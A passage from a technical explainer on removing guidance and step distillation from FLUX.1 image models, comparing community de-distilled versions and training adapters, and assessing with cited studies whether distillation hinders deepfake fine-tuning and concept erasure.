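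A real network fits this pattern only roughly, partly because [dev] may not follow the CFG formula exactly. Suppose it outputs 1.3 at w = 1, because Black Forest Labs never trained it there, and 3.0 at w = 3.5. The same algebra then gives a cond of 1.3 and an uncond of 0.62. CFG still reproduces [dev] at both strengths, but the recovered cond is wrong by 0.3. The de-distilled model copies this error, and anyone who fine-tunes the model has to correct it.

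The prediction without the prompt also has to be the same for every prompt. For one noisy image z, [dev]'s outputs for "a dog" might imply an unprompted prediction of 0.2, and its outputs for "a castle" might imply 0.3. The student can make only one prediction for an empty prompt, so it has to learn a compromise.

nyanko7 trained the student on 150,000 photographs from Unsplash, running 6,000 updates of 32 images each. That is 192,000 examples, so the run used most photographs only once. It took about 12 hours, and nyanko7 mentions having limited compute. The photographs served only to make z, so the student learned [dev]'s predictions for them, not how the photographs look. The student may still match [dev] less closely on drawings and paintings, because the training images were all photographs.

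The de-distilled model again needs two network runs per step, but it accepts negative prompts. InstantX's *flux-dev-de-distill-diffusers*, a conversion for Hugging Face's Diffusers library, includes an example with the negative prompt "bad photo", 24 steps and CFG at 3.5. InstantX warns of "a certain degree of quality degradation" compared with [dev]. It gives no measurements, but we would expect some loss from an approximate fit and a short training run.

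The restored guidance seems to work reasonably well. In Yang and colleagues' GenEval test, a de-distilled FLUX.1 with CFG scored nearly as well as the undistilled Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

nyanko7 published the model under the permissive MIT licence. This probably doesn't make it safe for commercial use, given [dev]'s own licence.

### Flux-Dev2Pro

ashen0209 took a simpler approach and fine-tuned [dev] on real images for a long time. Flux-Dev2Pro went through 3 million images twice, which makes 6 million examples, about 31 times as many as nyanko7 used. It kept the guidance input.

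The two methods treat [dev]'s errors differently. If [dev] outputs 1.3 where the correct unguided prediction is 1.0, nyanko7's method preserves the 1.3. Ordinary training with the guidance input at 1 would pull it towards 1.0, because the target comes from real images. But the result depends on which images the trainer chose. If the average target from those images is 1.1 at this point, the model learns 1.1. Flux-Dev2Pro has therefore probably absorbed some of the content and look of its 3 million pictures.

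ashen0209 describes the project as recovering Flux-pro from [dev]. At best it recovers the kind of prediction that an undistilled model makes. It can't recover [pro] itself.

Flux-Dev2Pro is mainly meant for training LoRAs, which users then attach to the ordinary [dev]. This keeps [dev]'s built-in guidance, so each step still needs only one run of the model. ashen0209 reports much better results than from training on [dev] directly and compares the procedure to training a LoRA on SDXL and using it on SDXL Turbo. As with Z-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, success depends on how well a LoRA trained on one set of weights works on another. Flux-Dev2Pro may be closer to [dev] than Z-Image is to Z-Image-Turbo, since neither FLUX model was trained for few-step generation, but ashen0209 gives no measurements.

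### Did LoRAs and fine-tunes improve?

The most detailed reports on flux-dev-de-distill come from one Hugging Face thread, *Kohya_ss now supports the model. I'm training now*. The user who started it, dsienra, had found it impossible to train many subjects at once on [dev], but trained a single LoRA on 11 people with the de-distilled model. The faces stayed separate, apart from slight mixing between "Diego man" and "Dani man", whose names are similar. In a later run with four people, the faces were distinct after 80 passes through the photographs but had all merged by 200. Removing the distillation therefore didn't prevent faces from merging when the model trained for too long.

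dsienra used these LoRAs on the ordinary [dev] as well and saw only a small loss of likeness. If that holds for other subjects, a user can train on the slow de-distilled model and still generate images at [dev]'s usual speed.

When dsienra also trained the text encoder and changed how the model handled the unused part of the prompt, the LoRA produced unrelated images, such as a dog instead of a person. Turning both options off fixed this, and a lower learning rate later improved the results. Several settings changed during these tests, so some of the improvement may have come from better settings.

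Other users in dsienra's thread were just as enthusiastic:

- One user's LoRA had been a "big failure" on [dev] but worked on the de-distilled model with nearly the same settings. The only setting the user mentions changing, the guidance value, should have had no effect on a model without a guidance input. The loss curves for the two runs were almost identical, so the loss gave no warning that one of them was failing.
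- Another reached in 326 updates most of what had taken 40,000 on [dev]. That user had also switched to a different training algorithm, so we can't credit the whole improvement to de-distillation.
- A third ran full fine-tunes and got far better images than from [dev], but found the model very prone to overfitting and collapse. Flux-Dev2Pro was steadier, followed prompts slightly less well and picked up fewer new concepts. This user got the best results by blending the two fine-tuned models, with 70% of the weight on Flux-Dev2Pro.

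Furkan Gözükara, who posts on Hugging Face as MonsterMMORPG, was more reserved. In *Thoroughly experimented with Fine-Tuning / DreamBooth training of Flux-dev-de-distill, PixelWave v03*, the two-man test described earlier, Gözükara used the same settings for [dev] and the community models. Flux-dev-de-distill almost matched [dev] in quality. It mixed the two faces slightly less, but still tended to give other men the faces it had learned. Gözükara saw no reason to use it except for training several concepts at once.

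These tests compared the models side by side, which makes them more useful than most users' reports, but they covered only two people, both men. Gözükara chose the settings for [dev], which may have given it an advantage, and he knew which model had made each image when he judged them. The enthusiastic users also knew which model they were judging, and most had come to the new model because they were unhappy with [dev].

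If guidance distillation were the main cause of bleeding on [dev], removing it should have made a large difference. dsienra saw a large difference, but Gözükara saw only a small one. Their methods may explain part of the disagreement, since dsienra trained LoRAs and Gözükara updated all the weights. Gözükara planned to repeat the tests on SD3.5 Large to see whether an undistilled model had the same problems. That would be a better test of distillation's effect, because it wouldn't depend on how well nyanko7 had removed the distillation.

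On the three tests of trainability, both de-distilled versions of [dev] clearly learn new material, perhaps more easily than [dev] does. They may start with slightly weaker abilities, judging by InstantX's warning and the user's report that Flux-Dev2Pro followed prompts less well. Using flux-dev-de-distill directly takes twice as many network runs as using [dev], though moving a LoRA trained on it back to [dev] avoids this.

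Wrong guidance settings also made the results easy to misjudge. Preview images from kohya's scripts looked terrible for flux-dev-de-distill because the software set [dev]'s guidance input instead of using real CFG. The user who ran full fine-tunes found that the model seemed to have learned nothing with CFG at 1 but worked well at higher values.

### Training adapters for few-step models

Ostris made a LoRA for [schnell] that removes the step distillation only while the user trains another LoRA, rather than permanently. According to *FLUX.1-schnell-training-adapter*, the user activates this adapter for training and turns it off to generate images, which then take the usual one to four steps. Ostris opened the repository on 17 August 2024, just over two weeks after the FLUX.1 launch. The adapter has the same Apache 2.0 licence as [schnell], so people can sell what they train with it.

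The clearest explanation of the method comes from a later adapter for another model. Ostris, in *Krea-2-Turbo Training Adapter*, describes a procedure with four steps:

1. Use the fast model to generate thousands of images in various sizes and shapes.
2. Train a LoRA on those images at a low learning rate (0.00001). This is the adapter.
3. Attach the adapter to the fast model and train a second LoRA on the user's own images.
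4. Remove the adapter and use the second LoRA with the original fast model.

Because the adapter is trained on the fast model's own images, it learns little new content. It mostly learns to make the averaged predictions that ordinary training requires. The user trains a LoRA with the adapter attached, then removes the adapter to generate images. If W is the fast model's weights, A is the adapter's change to them and L is the LoRA's change, the user trains with W + A + L and generates with W + L.

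The one-number example shows why this should work. The one-step student turns noise of 0.8 into +1 and noise of −0.8 into −1, and training it directly on new images at 4 and 6 moves both outputs to a blurred 5. With the adapter attached, both outputs start at 0, the average of the old images. Training moves them to 5, so the user's LoRA learns to add 5. Once the user removes the adapter, the student produces sharp outputs at 1 + 5 = 6 and −1 + 5 = 4.

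In a network with many layers, the changes don't add up exactly. The LoRA also learns only the average shift at this noise level. If the new images were at 2 and 8, their average would still be 5, and the student would still produce 4 and 6. An adapter is therefore better for adding to what the model already draws than for replacing it. Ostris recommends it for short runs on styles, concepts and characters.

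Ostris warns that the distillation still breaks down in longer runs, and that the images may show defects once the user removes the adapter. A likely reason is that the adapter works only partly. Suppose it moves the two outputs to +0.2 and −0.2 instead of 0. With enough training, the user's LoRA brings both to 5 by adding 4.8 to one and 5.2 to the other. Without the adapter, the student then produces 5.8 and 4.2, each a little closer to the blur. A short run may end before the LoRA has learned the small difference between the two additions.

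Results with the [schnell] adapter were mixed. In *training adapter doesn't work at all. very bad quality images*, affibox reported grainy, noisy pictures after both 1,000 and 2,000 updates and suspected that the software wasn't loading the adapter. Another user replied that the adapter worked and that about half of the images were nice. It was at least reliable enough for a commercial service to offer. *Flux 1 LoRA training*, documentation from the large model-sharing site Civitai, lists [schnell] as an option, trained with Ostris's AI Toolkit and run in four steps. The service doesn't let users train on other versions of FLUX.1, including de-distilled ones.

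An adapter makes it possible to pass all three tests at once, as long as the change is small. The fast model's own weights stay fixed, so removing the LoRA restores the original model. Unlike D-OPSD, an adapter doesn't require a text encoder with a counterpart that can process images. But its users have published almost no measurements, so it's hard to say how much likeness or sharpness a typical LoRA loses when the adapter is removed.

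### Turning [schnell] into a base model

Some developers wanted a permanently undistilled FLUX model that businesses could use freely. They started from [schnell] because its licence allowed this. Ostris released a beta of OpenFLUX.1 in early October 2024, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *ostris Releases OpenFLUX.1* (2024), and later developed it into *Flex.1-alpha*. The developer jimmycarter published another version, *LibreFLUX*, and lodestones began a much larger project, *Chroma*. The table compares the four models. Its LibreFLUX figures come from PromptLayer's *LibreFLUX*, a summary of the original model card.

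| | Weights | Training images | Computing time | Guidance | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFLUX.1 | 12 billion | Over 20,000, all made by [schnell] | Not published | CFG at about 3.5 | Apache 2.0 |
| LibreFLUX | 12 billion | About 500,000 | About 1,500 H100-hours | CFG at 2 to 5 | Apache 2.0 |
| Flex.1-alpha | 8 billion | [schnell]'s images, then new datasets | Not published | Built in, or CFG | Apache 2.0 |
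| Chroma | 8.9 billion | 5 million, chosen from 20 million | Over 6,000 H100-hours, with training still under way | CFG at 3 | Apache 2.0 |

At the Replicate price used earlier, about $5.50 an hour for one H100, training LibreFLUX would have cost roughly $8,200, and the first 6,000 H100-hours of training Chroma would have cost about $33,000.

**OpenFLUX.1.** Ostris merged the [schnell] adapter into the model and trained it further on images generated by [schnell], to break down the distillation without adding new content. Ostris told raulc0399 in *how did you train it?* that the prompts covered a wide range of subjects and the learning rate was low, to preserve as much knowledge as possible. This training was extremely slow. Training with CFG at 2 to 4 and an empty second prompt broke down the distillation much faster but left the model somewhat unstable, so Ostris finished with ordinary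 training.

The thread doesn't give the loss for the faster stage. If Ostris compared the guided result with the ordinary target, both effects make sense. Guidance would multiply any error in the prediction with the prompt by w, which would speed up training but also push that prediction to the wrong value. For example, if the prediction without the prompt is 0.2, the target is 1.0 and w = 3.5, the guided result matches the target when the prediction with the prompt is only about 0.43. Ordinary training would then have to bring that prediction back up to 1.0.

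In the card for the October beta of *OpenFLUX.1*, Ostris described the distillation as "mostly trained out", and about nine more versions followed over the next months. The model had lost [schnell]'s speed, as the theory predicts. On Replicate, where Ostris hosts it as *openflux.1*, an image typically takes up to 60 seconds on an A100, an older data-centre card.

jimmycarter's LibreFLUX removes most of FLUX's aesthetic tuning as well as the distillation, according to the project description quoted in PromptHero's *LibreFLUX GGUF (Schnell de-distilled)*. This makes it "a lot uglier" than the original but potentially easier to fine-tune towards a new kind of image. jimmycarter trained it through a LoKr with 3.2 billion weights, far larger than an ordinary LoRA and about a quarter the size of the model itself. LibreFLUX also accepts prompts twice as long as [schnell] does.

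The first two tests of trainability can give opposite results, as LibreFLUX shows. According to Scrapbox's *LibreFLUX*, a Japanese user's notes, the model seemed to have lost so much of its ability to draw anime that anime prompts gave something close to noise. But another developer trained an anime model, AnimePro-FLUX, from it without obvious trouble. That developer seems to have merged the result back into [schnell], and the merged model runs without CFG. If so, the developer used the slow model for training and the fast one for generation, much as ashen0209 had intended with Flux-Dev2Pro.

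**Flex.1-alpha.** After the last version of OpenFLUX.1, Ostris began training on new images and shrinking the network. Flex.1-alpha has 8 of the larger transformer blocks, compared with 19 in FLUX.1 [dev]. It needed CFG at first, but Ostris then trained a new guidance input so that it could generate images with one run per step, as [dev] does.

Ostris trained this guidance input without changing the model's other weights. Users can bypass it for fine-tuning, which then works as it would on an undistilled model, and turn it back on to generate images. In [dev], the built-in guidance affects all the weights, and setting the input to 1 may only approximately turn it off. Ostris's guidance input may work less well after a long fine-tune, because Ostris trained it with the old weights, but users can then use CFG instead.

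Flex.1-alpha typically takes up to 16 seconds to generate an image on Replicate, and each image costs about 1.5 cents. It runs on a different GPU from OpenFLUX.1, but its smaller network and single run per step probably explain much of the difference in time. Its successor, Flex.2-preview, keeps the guidance input and adds tools for filling in parts of an image and controlling its composition.

lodestones trained **Chroma** on a mixture of anime, furry art, other artwork and photographs, partly to restore anatomy that FLUX.1 couldn't draw. lodestones also replaced 3.3 billion of [schnell]'s weights with 250 million, after finding that the originals did little more than supply the network with the current noise level. The replacement took a day on one RTX 3090.

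Ordinary FLUX training rarely samples noise levels close to 0 or 1, and lodestones sampled them more often to prevent sudden jumps in the loss. This may also have helped remove the distillation more completely, because step distillation conflicts most with ordinary training at high noise.

lodestones also changed how the program pairs noise with images. In ordinary training the pairing is random, which is why the student's output for noise of 0.8 moves from +1 to the blurred average. Chroma's method looks for a better match within each batch. If a batch contains the images +1 and −1 and noise samples of 0.8 and −0.8, it pairs 0.8 with +1 and −0.8 with −1, and there is less to average. With real images the effect is much weaker, because even the best match in a batch is far from close. lodestones used the method to speed up training, not to keep few-step generation.

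In *Chroma1-Base*, lodestones recommends the finished base model as a starting point for fine-tuning. The card's example uses 40 steps with CFG, which means 80 network runs, compared with one to four for [schnell]. For speed, lodestones released a separate version, Chroma1-Flash, with the guidance built in.

### Removing distillation or making a new model

If a project only removes the distillation, the model should still generate the same things, but with more steps or with CFG. In the one-number example, a de-distilled model still produces −1 and +1. A model trained on other images until it produces 4 and 6 is also no longer distilled, but it is largely a new model.

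flux-dev-de-distill is closest to pure removal, because all its targets came from [dev]. OpenFLUX.1 is fairly close, since it trained on [schnell]'s images. Flux-Dev2Pro and LibreFLUX used enough new pictures to change what the model knows, and the near-loss of anime in LibreFLUX is one result. Chroma, with a different network and 5 million new images, is mostly a new model that began with [schnell]'s weights. lodestones even calls the work a pretraining run.

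Chroma is strong evidence against the claim that nobody could train the public FLUX.1 models. A single developer with donated money trained the most heavily distilled one at very large scale and got a usable base model. But we can infer little from Chroma about how much compute it takes to remove distillation, because most of the 6,000 hours probably went into teaching the model new pictures. We also don't know how much [schnell]'s weights helped, because lodestones didn't train the same network from random weights for comparison.

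### What de-distillation can't recover

None of these projects could recover the weights of [pro]. Many different sets of weights produce nearly the same outputs, so no one can determine the weights of [pro] from the outputs of [dev]. [pro] may also be a larger network, in which case [dev] might be too small to hold everything [pro] learned.

De-distillation also can't restore what the student never learned. Suppose the teacher produced −1 and +1 equally often, but the few-step student produces +1 90% of the time. If a developer trains the student on its own images, it becomes an ordinary many-step model that still produces +1 90% of the time, so it has no more variety than the few-step one. If the student never produced −1, its images include no examples of −1 to train on.

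Gandikota and Bau's experiments with SDXL suggest that a student's weights may hold more variety than appears in its images. Training the student on its own images wouldn't recover this variety and could even erase it. Training on new photographs might recover it, but they also add their own biases, and without the teacher nobody can tell whether the student has recovered old knowledge or learned something new.

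Later tuning survives in a similar way. nyanko7's student copied [dev]'s predictions, so it should also have copied any tendency toward glossy skin and blurred backgrounds. jimmycarter removed most of that tuning from LibreFLUX, but this made its images look worse.

### After developers released undistilled weights

Alibaba's team released Z-Image-Turbo in November 2025 without its undistilled counterpart. Jaret Burkett, who goes by Ostris, quickly made both a training adapter and a de-distilled checkpoint for the released model. *Engineering Notes* (2025), published six days after the release, described how to train LoRAs for it with AI Toolkit.

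The adapter works like the one for [schnell]. People can also leave it on while generating images to undo Z-Image-Turbo's distillation, according to Burkett's *Z-Image-Turbo Training Adapter*. Burkett trained the checkpoint, *Z-Image-De-Turbo*, on images generated by Turbo, for people who wanted to fine-tune for longer than the adapter allowed. It needs 20 to 30 steps with CFG at 2 to 3, which means 40 to 60 network runs instead of Turbo's 8. Burkett expected LoRAs trained on it to stay compatible with Turbo.

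The release of the undistilled Z-Image in January 2026 removed the main reason to use De-Turbo for large fine-tunes. The official *Z-Image-Turbo* model card rates Z-Image's pictures as medium in variety and Turbo's as low. De-Turbo was trained on Turbo's pictures, so it probably has the same limitation. Users of the undistilled model could also generate pictures in a few steps with *Z Image Fun Lora Distill*. Its developers made it without Turbo's weights and later added a four-step version.

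The adapters remained useful because most people want to generate images with the fast model, and LoRAs trained on Z-Image worked poorly on Turbo in Jiang and colleagues' test. An adapter lets people train a LoRA on the same weights they will use it with. RunComfy recommends using one for Z-Image-Turbo to avoid "Turbo drift", its name for the gradual loss of few-step generation.

Ostris made the adapter for Krea 2 Turbo even though Krea had published the undistilled Raw checkpoint on the same day as Turbo. The adapter reached about 20,000 downloads in one month. Ostris acknowledges that people could train on Raw, but suggests that training on Turbo might give better results. Krea recommends training on Raw, and neither has published a comparison.

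Undistilled weights save developers a good deal of work on larger projects because there is no distillation to remove. lodestones, who had spent thousands of GPU-hours turning [schnell] into Chroma, later fine-tuned Krea 2 under the name Kroma. The first two versions ran only at Turbo speed, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *Kroma v0.3* (2026). The third, released in August 2026, includes a full fine-tune of the undistilled Raw weights and a separate Turbo version that takes 8 to 12 steps.

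## Whether distillation protects against harmful fine-tuning

Training a LoRA on photographs of a stranger is no harder than training one on photographs of a friend. If distillation gets in the way of fine-tuning, it might also get in the way of people who want to make sexual images of someone without consent, and a developer could then count it as a safeguard. The argument needs three premises:

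1. Distillation makes a model costlier to fine-tune.
2. Harmful uses require fine-tuning.
3. The extra cost lasts.

Black Forest Labs does not list distillation among its safeguards for FLUX.2 [dev]. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviews what developers can do to limit non-consensual sexual imagery. It discusses filtering the training data, training the finished model to suppress such content, testing it under fine-tuning and releasing it in stages, but not distillation.

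They do make a general case that would support it. In their view, obstacles reduce harm even when determined people can get round them. They compare this with online piracy, where removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%. They also point out that many people who make these images are teenagers with little technical skill, whom a modest obstacle might stop.

### The extra cost falls mostly on large projects

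Distillation added little difficulty to training small LoRAs on FLUX.1 [dev], since users were doing so within two weeks of the model's release. Few-step models are harder to fine-tune with ordinary training, but they mainly lose their speed, and someone who wants abusive pictures of one person may not mind waiting for 30 steps.

Any extra cost also matters much less for a likeness than for a new domain. At the rental price used earlier, a short LoRA run costs less than $2 and a very large fine-tune of FLUX.1 about $34,000. If distillation made both ten times as expensive, the LoRA would still cost less than $20, while the large fine-tune would cost about $340,000. Higher costs would therefore stop community projects long before they stopped someone training a LoRA on a folder of photographs.

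Teaching sexual content to a model that lacks it takes more work, so distillation could hinder it more. But once one person does it and shares the result, everyone else can download it.

Ziv and Sharif report weak evidence that few-step models also resist harmful training. They tested an existing attack that trains an adapter to restore a concept that a defender has removed, and it barely raised the rate of unsafe images. They suggest that the attack failed for the same reasons that concept removal often fails on these models. However, they give no figures, and their own removal method may partly explain the result.

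### Harmful adapters on public platforms

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), an Oxford Internet Institute study, found 34,439 models on Civitai that users had tagged "Celebrity" by December 2024. Together they had been downloaded almost 15 million times, and 80% were LoRAs. Fine-tuning was therefore a common way to make deepfakes, meaning fabricated pictures of real people.

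They then labelled a smaller sample by hand, taken from Civitai and Hugging Face:

| | FLUX | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the sample | 4,358 | 10,991 |
| Made to depict a real person | 1,271 (29%) | 810 (7%) |

FLUX accounted for 61% of the deepfake models in this sample, although it had been out for only five months. About 96% of the deepfake models depicted women. Uploads of celebrity models to Civitai also jumped in August 2024, the month FLUX.1 came out.

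The 61% doesn't apply to the full set of 34,439, because the sample included only models with "Flux", "SD" or "Stable Diffusion" in their names, and people may have been more likely to mention the newer model. The counts also don't separate [dev] from [schnell], but this matters little here because both are distilled. Distillation didn't prevent this use, though an undistilled FLUX.1 might have attracted more of it.

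People who can't train a model themselves can pay someone else to do it. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, studied 4,847 requests on Civitai that offered a reward, posted between October 2023 and January 2025. Tools for steering a model towards content it was not trained to make, chiefly LoRAs, dominated the requests, and 323 were for the likeness of a real person. If distillation makes a model harder to fine-tune, that may stop an unskilled person from doing it but only raise the price a skilled trainer charges.

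Newer evidence weakens the premise that harmful uses require fine-tuning. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 24,105 sexual images and videos of real people from a 4chan board over 41 days in early 2026. About 56% depicted non-celebrities. Many current tools work from a single photograph, so users don't need to train a model on the person depicted. Adapters for particular people still mattered for celebrities, who have many photographs online.

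A commercial detector identified FLUX as the likely source of 15.3% of the fully generated images. FLUX was also the base of 29.5% of the 4,216 fine-tuned models that users shared, while SDXL, which is undistilled, was the base of 35.9%. These shares reflect the models' age and popularity as well as how easily people can train them, so they don't measure the effect of distillation.

Some abuse involves no fine-tuning. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) maps the technologies behind such images and includes closed commercial models that people can misuse through a chatbot or an API. Making open models harder to train doesn't prevent the misuse of these closed models.

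### How long an obstacle lasts

The added difficulty of training FLUX.1 decreased quickly. Developers published training tools, adapters and de-distilled versions within about two months, and anyone could use them. By 2026, people could also download undistilled models of similar or better quality.

Harmful models are also hard to withdraw once they exist. Kamachee and colleagues report that after Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, users uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Cui and colleagues found an archive where 63% of the fine-tuned models had disappeared from their original host at least once but were still available. Delaying the first such model by a few weeks therefore does little to protect people later.

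In 2022, Stability AI made Stable Diffusion 2 less useful for abuse by filtering adult images out of its training data. Kamachee and colleagues later found 186 adult fine-tuned models for it on Civitai, compared with 37,075 for Stable Diffusion 1. They consider this a notable success for filtering, but acknowledge that other differences between the models may have contributed.

But their ratios of adult to non-adult models imply that Stable Diffusion 2 had only about 900 non-adult fine-tuned models, compared with about 76,000 for its predecessor. People largely avoided Stable Diffusion 2 for every purpose. The ratio of adult to non-adult models fell by a factor of about 2.5, a real effect but much smaller than the raw counts suggest. Many people who wanted adult content probably stayed with Stable Diffusion 1. A distilled model that was truly hard to train could drive people to other models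 in the same way.

### Unsafe images from few-step models

Distillation can also make a model less safe before anyone fine-tunes it. Ziv and Sharif compared SD3.5 Large with its four-step student, SD3.5 Large Turbo, and FLUX.1 [dev] with a four-step student they had distilled themselves.

They generated five images for each of 1,000 sexually explicit prompts from a public dataset, then checked the images with two programs. NudeNet looks for exposed body parts, and SD-Checker, the filter supplied with early versions of Stable Diffusion, compares an image with a list of unsafe concepts.

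| Model | Steps | Flagged by NudeNet | Prompts with at least one of five images flagged by NudeNet | Flagged by SD-Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Large | 28 | 24.3% | 52.4% | 54.2% |
| SD3.5 Large Turbo | 4 | 32.3% | 58.7% | 66.5% |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 50 | 25.6% | 55.7% | 61.1% |
| Ziv and Sharif's student | 4 | 32.8% | 63.9% | 70.7% |
| FLUX.1 [schnell] | 4 | 23.5% | 51.9% | 56.2% |

Both students produced more nudity than their teachers by every measure. FLUX.1 [schnell] produced slightly less than [dev], but [dev] may not be its teacher, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effects of distillation.

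Part of the increase may come from taking fewer steps. When Ziv and Sharif ran [dev] at 16 steps instead of 50, the share of images that NudeNet flagged rose from 25.6% to 28.1%. For SD3.5 Large, going from 28 steps to 16 made almost no difference (24.3% to 24.9%).

The evidence that few-step students are less safe is good for nudity but mixed for violence. On violent prompts, a third detector flagged a larger share of images from Ziv and Sharif's student (59.7%) than from [dev] (54.6%), but a smaller share from SD3.5 Large Turbo (56.4%) than from SD3.5 Large (62.3%).

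### Removing a concept from a few-step model

Developers and researchers sometimes try to remove a model's ability to generate certain content, such as nudity. This is called concept erasure, and it is usually done by fine-tuning, so anything that makes a model hard to fine-tune can also hinder efforts to make it safer.

One widely used method, ESD, trains the model to move away from the concept when a prompt asks for it. Its target is

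target = uncond − η(cond − uncond)

where "cond" is now the original model's prediction for the concept and η sets the strength. In the running example, with predictions of 1.0 and 0.2 and η = 1, the target is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The trained model thus answers the prompt by moving away from the concept.

Ziv and Sharif tested ESD, EraseAnything and UCE. EraseAnything trains a LoRA and was developed for newer models like FLUX. UCE changes some of the weights with a formula instead of training. The table gives the percentage of images that NudeNet flagged.

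| Method | SD3.5 Large | SD3.5 Large Turbo | FLUX.1 [dev] | Ziv and Sharif's student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 32.3 | 25.6 | 32.8 |
| ESD | 8.2 | 15.0 | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| EraseAnything | 14.8 | 29.9 | 8.2 | 16.3 |
| UCE | 18.5 | 22.5 | 21.1 | 27.8 |

After each method was applied, the student still generated more unsafe images than its teacher, but it had also generated more beforehand. The share of the original rate that each method removed is therefore a fairer comparison. EraseAnything removed 39% of it from SD3.5 Large and 7% from Turbo, while ESD removed 66% from SD3.5 Large and 54% from Turbo. ESD worked almost equally well on both models in the FLUX pair (78% and 74%).

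UCE, which involves no training, removed a larger share from Turbo (30%) than from its teacher (24%). This suggests that erasing the concept from Turbo is difficult mainly because the model is hard to train, not because the concept is more deeply embedded in it.

Ziv and Sharif also applied EraseAnything to [dev] before distilling it. Separately, they trained EraseAnything LoRAs on both teachers and attached them to the students. Neither approach made a student as safe as its treated teacher, but the transferred LoRAs came closest. Both approaches need the teacher's weights, so outsiders can't use them when a developer keeps the teacher private.

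### Two proposed causes

Ziv and Sharif compared the weight changes from learning to be fast with those from learning to avoid a concept, and found them almost unrelated during the early part of distillation. This suggests that the cause is not the two kinds of learning pushing the weights in opposite directions, and Ziv and Sharif propose two other causes.

One is fragility. As described earlier, a small change to the weights alters the predictions of SD3.5 Large Turbo and [schnell] much more than those of the models they were compared with. Training that gradually moves a many-step model away from a concept can change a few-step model abruptly. Ziv and Sharif's own student was hardly more fragile than [dev], and ESD worked well on it.

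The other is a distorted concept direction. ESD gets the direction of its push from the difference between cond and uncond, which is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 for the undistilled model in the example. A student with a built-in guidance strength of 3.5 predicts 3.0 for the prompt, so the difference becomes 2.8. The target then moves from −0.6 to 0.2 − 2.8 = −2.6, which makes the training push much too hard.

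In a real model, the direction can change as well as the size. Ziv and Sharif measured the change in direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions match and 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.64 between their own student and [dev], 0.30 between SD3.5 Large Turbo and its teacher, and 0.07 between [schnell] and [dev]. The last figure is harder to interpret because [schnell] may have had a different teacher.

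In a check on the role of guidance, raising [dev]'s guidance input from 1 to 3.5 made the difference between its two predictions 3.6 times as large, close to the 3.5 times that the CFG formula predicts. This is some of the best evidence that [dev] follows the formula between those two values, although it concerns only the size of the difference.

Removing the concept with the guidance input at 1 worked less well than removing it at 3.5, which is evidence against built-in guidance being the main problem. After EraseAnything had trained [dev] at 1, NudeNet flagged 13.8% of the images generated at the usual setting of 3.5, compared with 8.2% after training at 3.5. The smaller difference at 1 may have given the method a weaker training signal. What [dev] learned at 1 may also have carried over only partly to 3.5, which would matter for ordinary LoRAs trained at 1 too. Ziv and Sharif acknowledge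 that they have not fully explained the cause.

### DICE

Ziv and Sharif then designed a removal method for few-step models, called DICE. It trains a LoRA using a loss with three terms:

- the ESD term, which moves the model away from the concept
- a term that reduces how much attention the network pays to the concept's words in the prompt
- a term that keeps the predictions close to those of the original student

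The training inputs are the student's own images mixed with noise at levels spread evenly over the whole range. Taking the inputs from a few-step generation run instead would concentrate training near pure noise, where these models are most fragile. Training takes about five minutes on one data-centre GPU.

On [schnell], DICE reduced the share of images that NudeNet flagged from 23.5% to 4.6%, compared with 16.1% for the best earlier method. With DICE, the share was 3.2% on SD3.5 Large Turbo, compared with 15.0%, and 5.3% on Ziv and Sharif's own student, compared with 8.4%. Scores for ordinary images at four steps fell by less than 2%.

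The third term was important. When Ziv and Sharif replaced the student's own predictions with the ordinary flow-matching target, the rate rose from 4.6% to 10.3% on [schnell] and from 3.2% to 12.5% on Turbo. This fits the earlier finding that few-step models are easier to train when the target comes from their own predictions.

DICE is still far from complete protection. SD-Checker flagged 27% of images from the treated [schnell] and 43% from the treated Turbo. Prompts written to get around concept removal succeeded in 12% to 50% of attempts, depending on the model and the type of attack, compared with 73% to 94% without removal.

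Few-step distillation therefore made training harder for the defenders in this case. They largely overcame the problem for nudity by designing a method suited to these models. People with harmful aims could also benefit from better training methods, so the difficulty of training distilled models is a poor safeguard.

### Methods designed to resist harmful fine-tuning

Some researchers try to make models resist harmful fine-tuning, an approach they call immunization. *IMMA* (2023) was an early example for image models. The developer simulates someone fine-tuning the model on a harmful concept, then adjusts the weights so that this training works poorly. *GIFT* (2025) has the same aim but puts more emphasis on preserving the model's ability to generate and learn safe concepts.

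With these methods, a developer chooses what the model should resist learning, such as nudity or a particular artist's style, and tries to leave other training unaffected. Distillation is less selective, and affects a LoRA of a product and a LoRA of a stranger's face in much the same way. Even a selective method would be hard to apply to likenesses, because the same kind of training is harmless or abusive depending on whether the person has agreed to it.

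Even methods designed to resist harmful fine-tuning have not held up well so far. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, evaluated four such methods, including IMMA. They found that none protects reliably and that treated models often relearned the harmful ability nearly as well as untreated ones. They did not evaluate GIFT. It would be surprising if distillation, which developers use for speed, protected models better than methods designed to do so.

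A developer could test whether distillation works as a safeguard by measuring how much harmful fine-tuning the teacher and the student each need before they produce unwanted images. Tests like this seem to be rare. Kamachee and colleagues looked at the technical reports for ten popular open video models, and none mentioned testing the model under harmful fine-tuning.
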